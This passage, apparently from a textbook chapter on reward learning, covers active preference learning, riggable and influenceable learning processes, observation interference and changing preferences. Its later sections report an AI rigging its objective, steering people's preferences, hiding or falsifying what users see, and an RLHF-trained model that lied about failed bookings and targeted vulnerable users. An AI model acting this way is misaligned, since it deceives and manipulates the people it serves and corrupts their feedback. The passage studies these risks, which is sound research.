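Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse this effect for predictions in general. Let $f^\star$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best approximation that the model allows, and $\hat f$ the model after training. The mean squared error is

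$$\mathbb{E}[(\bar f-f^\star)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(\hat f-\bar f)^2]+2\,\mathbb{E}[(\bar f-f^\star)(\hat f-\bar f)].$$

No choice of data changes the first term. The second is the error from limited or unrepresentative data. The third is positive if the two kinds of error tend to point the same way and negative if they partly cancel, so actively chosen data can make a wrong model's predictions worse or better.

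When a straight line was fitted to data from a curve, choosing data by balancing information gain against representativeness worked better than choosing by information gain alone or at random. Also looking for data whose errors might cancel worked better still. When a wrong model was used to locate sources of sound, the error under information gain alone rose slightly as data came in. These tests involved physical measurements and drug levels, not human answers.

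Results for preferences are also mixed. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, an active learner lost a lot of accuracy on some measures and only a little on others when people resolved their conflicts in ways its response model didn't allow for. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found a large benefit in simulation, where active questions saved 18 hours of human experiments compared with random ones. The relative benefit was larger when answers were noisier. But when the reward model was linear and the true reward was not, the share of wrongly predicted preferences never fell below 10%, even with active questions. A more flexible model kept improving.

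A language model that stands in for a person can introduce its own errors. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a judge's errors may cancel out over an ordinary mix of questions but not over an actively chosen one. For example, if a judge favours longer answers about history and shorter ones about cooking, a learner that asks mostly about history will wrongly conclude that people like long answers.

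Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, tested a method that chooses which comparisons to collect in order to learn which language model is best for each prompt. The method doesn't assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Real preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce. The method samples pairs more often when their outcome is uncertain, then corrects the estimates for bias. In simulations and on three sets of language-model comparisons, it often identified the best models with fewer comparisons than uniform sampling did.

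None of these experiments tested both active and random questions on people whose true preferences the researchers knew, so they can't show how often active choice makes things worse in practice. The correction also aims only to recover a target that doesn't depend on which questions the learner asks. Roy and colleagues define that target as the Bradley–Terry scores that come closest to the true choice probabilities when every pair counts equally. For the owner who misclicks, these are the scores with two gaps of 2.3 points, which still lead the learner to recommend the ramp.

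## When the agent can influence what it learns about its objective

The delivery robot could spread sand on the ramp. If this raises the chance of grip from 0.6 to 0.9, the ramp is worth 8 instead of 2. This is ordinary control, because the robot has changed the world and the same reward function scores the delivery before and after. The robot could also influence its owner's answer about the lawn, for example by showing the owner attractive pictures of tyre tracks until the owner says that wheel marks are fine. This changes the standard by which the robot scores success. The robot now scores crossing the lawn at 10 instead of −10, although the crossing is no better by what the owner wanted at the start.

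A robot with a perfect model of its owner's responses can also steer the owner toward the answer the robot prefers, and more accurate predictions make this easier.

### A child who chooses which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who learns which career to pursue by asking one parent. The parent answers "banker" or "doctor", and the child adopts the matching reward function, $R_B$ or $R_D$. The child can earn a reward of 10 under $R_B$ but only 1 under $R_D$, because it is easier to succeed as a banker.

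In general, a learning process is a rule that assigns a probability $P(R\mid h)$ to each reward function after each history $h$ of actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if the agent's actions can only reveal facts about the environment that already determine the reward function, or at least its probabilities. Formally, each possible environment $\mu$ must have its own fixed probabilities $P(R\mid\mu)$ such that

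$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

A process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, both at the start and from any later point. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. The child's rule can be any of these, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

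| The child's belief | The learning process is |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child learns the same fact by asking either one. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking and is choosing a career by choosing which parent to ask.

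When the parents' answers are independent, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the choice of parent can't change the average. But in one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of $R_B$ without ruling out this environment, so the formula requires $R_B$ to be correct in it. A child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of $R_D$, so the formula also requires $R_D$ to be correct there, and no fixed fact about the environment can satisfy both requirements.

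An agent can exploit this kind of process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent's reward is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because it then gets rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

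### A loss under every objective

Riggable learning can be worse. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 under both reward functions, and the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor".

| Choice | Score under $R_B$ | Score under $R_D$ | Reward function adopted | Score the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | $R_B$ | 9 |
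| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | $R_D$ | 1 |

The child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father is better under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a sure loss of this kind. They also show that, for every riggable process, the agent would accept such a loss under some reassignment of the reward functions to the possible outcomes of learning.

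### What the person would have said

One remedy is to base the agent's objective on what it would have learned if it had behaved in some fixed way. Suppose the agent must maximise whatever reward function someone writes down and puts in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could forge the message and choose its own reward function. If it must instead maximise the reward function that the person would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by forging the message.

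To apply this, the designer chooses a default policy $\pi_0$ and sets

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h).$$

These probabilities depend only on the environment, so the resulting process is uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy on a small grid. Money for the banker is one square north of the agent, a stethoscope for the doctor is one square south, the father is one square west, and the mother is two squares east. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the agent's score. A standard agent gives each reward function a probability of one half until it visits a parent, and it adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so its objective is whatever she would say. The table gives the score of each agent's best policy, with the mother's answer as the correct objective.

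| The agent's belief | Standard agent's behaviour | Score it counts | Correct score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

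In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because $R_B$ becomes certain only once it hears that answer. In the second row, it avoids both parents, because if it heard "doctor" it could no longer count the money as a success.

These experiments illustrate the pathologies but don't test whether the remedy finds the right objective, since the mother's answer is correct by definition. If the default policy had been to visit the father, the counterfactual agent in the first row would have gone for the stethoscope. The designer therefore has to choose a default policy that leads to trustworthy answers.

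The agent also has to work out what a person would have said in a situation that may never occur. Once the delivery robot has shown its owner the pictures, asking again won't reveal what the owner would have said without them. Armstrong and colleagues add that the designer must rigorously define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance. A learning process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so it is hard to combine the remedy with letting people correct the robot as they go.

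### Which assumption fails

For the standard agent on the grid, an answer that it can already predict can have value, and a free answer can have negative value. Ordinarily, neither is possible. The values here leave out the penalty for walking. Before asking, the agent gives $R_B$ a probability of one half, so taking the money is worth 5. If it knows that both parents will say "doctor", an answer is worth 1 − 5 = −4. If it knows that the mother will say "banker", her answer is worth 10 − 5 = 5.

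The assumption of a fixed reward function fails here. Pruss (2026) states it as the requirement that learning an experiment's result does not change the expected utility of any combination of wager and result. The child's answer violates this requirement because it determines how much each career is worth.

The proof fails at its first step, which requires the agent's possible later beliefs to average out to its present one. The agent whose parents will both say "doctor" gives $R_B$ a probability of 0.5 now, but knows that this will be 0 after it asks. If the learning process is unriggable, the averaging holds again for reward functions. Uninfluenceability is a stronger condition, under which the objective is an ordinary unknown fact about the world, so the theorem applies again.

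### Multiplying one objective by ten

An agent that can't influence any answers still has to compare rewards across candidate objectives, and these may not share a scale. Suppose the owner cares either about speed or about the lawn, with equal probability. If the owner cares about speed, crossing the lawn earns 1 and the path earns 0. If the owner cares about the lawn, it is the other way round. The robot may ask one of two questions:

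- "Are you in a hurry?" An owner who cares about speed always says yes, and one who cares about the lawn says yes half the time.
- "Do you mind wheel marks?" An owner who cares about the lawn always says yes, and one who cares about speed says yes 60% of the time.

Multiplying every reward of the owner who cares about the lawn by 10 would not change any of that owner's choices, but it would swap the values of the two questions.

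| Scale of the lawn objective | Value of the question about hurry | Value of the question about marks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0 | 0.20 |

With the larger scale, the robot takes the path unless it is nearly certain that the owner cares about speed. Only a "no" to the question about wheel marks can make it that certain. Scale also affects the child's choice. If $R_D$ gave a reward of 10 instead of 1, the child would ask the father, because 10 is more than 9.

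Uncertainty about the dynamics doesn't cause this problem of scale, because a single reward function scores the outcomes that every candidate model predicts. When the objective is uncertain, the robot can estimate the scale from how often the owner makes mistakes, but then an owner who answers carefully seems to care more than one who answers carelessly. A designer could make every candidate objective range from 0 to 1, but this treats a mild preference like a strong one. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has a chapter on the corresponding problem of comparing how much is at stake according to different moral theories.

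### Hiding information from the person

An assistant may also influence what the person sees, sometimes for the person's own good. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study assistance games in which each player sees only part of the situation. An action interferes with the person's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give the person strictly more information.

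The best assistant often reveals more than it has to. In one example, it installs software that has a 50% chance of working, and it can switch on a log that shows any error. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without the log, the person does best by not running it, which earns 0. With the log, the person can run it only when the software works, which raises the expected reward to 0.5, so the best assistant switches the log on.

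Interference can help when the assistant knows something it can't tell the person. Suppose a person has to choose a version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors (GPUs), from a list. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible with the person's other software. It can't send messages, but it can remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, and the person can then pick from the rest without suspecting that any were removed.

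Each removal is interference when judged as a single action, but a person who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that the players can always achieve the best result without it. This extends the theorem about free information to two cooperating players. If the assistant has no private information or can send unlimited free messages, the players don't need single interfering actions either. Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time and people may misunderstand them.

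An assistant can also interfere in order to query the person's preferences. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster. Both use ordinary processors (CPUs) and differ only in the processor's maker, which the person hardly cares about. Later the assistant will have to choose between a CPU machine and a GPU machine on the person's behalf. If it displays one of the current two as a GPU machine, the person's choice will reveal which type they prefer. The assistant provokes an informative response, as the car does when it nudges into the next lane, but it does so by showing the person something false.

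The person could avoid this by using a code, such as choosing the first computer to signal a preference for GPUs, but few people would think of that. Messages from the assistant alone don't remove the incentive, because the assistant needs information that only the person has. If both can send messages freely, they can do as well as possible without interference, even when the person simply picks the better option each time.

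People's mistakes provide another incentive. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better setting, leaving its expected value at 4. A person who makes Boltzmann errors with $\beta=1$ averages 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because people often choose the wrong setting when they know the difference is only 1. The gain from the summary is small and depends entirely on the response model.

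Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide some of them. With no private information, the assistant gained nothing by hiding products. As its private information increased, it did best by hiding more products, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also destroyed the person's own information about it. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five.

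*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to influence how people express their preferences so that their answers fit the response model the learner assumes. This doesn't change the true reward function, so answers that fit the model better are better evidence about it.

### When preferences themselves change

Many preferences change regardless of what the agent does. *HorizonBench* (2026) simulates users whose preferences change after events in their lives. A system that relies on an earlier preference then ranks its responses by a reward that no longer matches what the user wants. *AcCoRD* (2026) includes preferences that users don't know they have until they see the relevant information, so direct questions can't reveal them. The robot's owner may not know that they dislike wheel marks until they see some. Showing the owner a picture of wheel marks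 is then a way to learn about the objective, but it may also help form it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a Dynamic Reward MDP. The person's reward parameters $\theta$ can change at each step, and the agent's actions can affect them through a transition function $T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$. Each $\theta$ defines a reward for every step, including steps at which the person has a different $\theta$.

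In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at 100. If the system scores each step by Bob's rating at the time, showing him the theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone scores 30. The original Bob would rate the three exposures at −300.

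Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count, and find a flaw in each.

| Preferences that count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | The system converts Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Those held at the end | The system converts Bob even with a single step |
| Those held at the start | A Bob who starts as a conspiracy theorist can never change his mind |
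| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help the person develop better ones |
| Those held at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter their natural course | The system can often do nothing useful |
| Those held now, looking one step ahead | The system still offers clickbait, which pays off at once |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set that is |
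| All of them, so that none rates the system worse than inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

Serving the initial preferences can even make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that maximises his initial reward function pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one.

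Treating $\theta$ as part of the state, as a planner over beliefs would, doesn't settle which preferences count. Gathering more information doesn't settle it either, because the problem remains even when the system already knows every reward function and how each one changes, as Carroll and colleagues assume. They also describe a personal trainer that can nudge a tired woman, Diana, to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but she is glad of it once she is energised. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, so a rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, yet many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories.

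Training on people's reactions can produce harmful influence in practice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model's attempts to book a ticket failed, but the users couldn't see this and tended to disapprove when it mentioned an error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether they should travel. The users still wanted their tickets, so the model had corrupted the feedback without changing their preferences.

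In a therapy setting where only some users approved when the model encouraged harmful behaviour, the model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character. It encouraged harmful behaviour in them and behaved properly with the rest, even when they made up just 2% of users. Filtering the training conversations with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were simulated, so the experiments show what such training can reward but don't measure how many real people would respond this way.

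Researchers disagree about how cautious a system should be when it can influence preferences. The last rule in the table, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, requires the system's policy to score at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that can't be improved under one reward function without scoring worse under another. For both Bob and Diana, only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too restrictive, but suggest that if no helpful action passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

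Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that such a rule would probably result in inaction in most real situations. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and want designers to regulate it. Their system would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being within several constraints. One limits how far the system may set short-term wants against long-term values, and another limits how strongly the person would reject what happened, judging by their final preferences.

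The limit based on final preferences would, by itself, allow the system to convert Bob, since the converted Bob approves. Kanwal and Tran also want to prevent manipulation and false beliefs, and these safeguards would have to protect him. Someone must still decide what counts as manipulation and how strict each limit should be. Kanwal and Tran's proposal is a mathematical sketch, which they have not tested on people.
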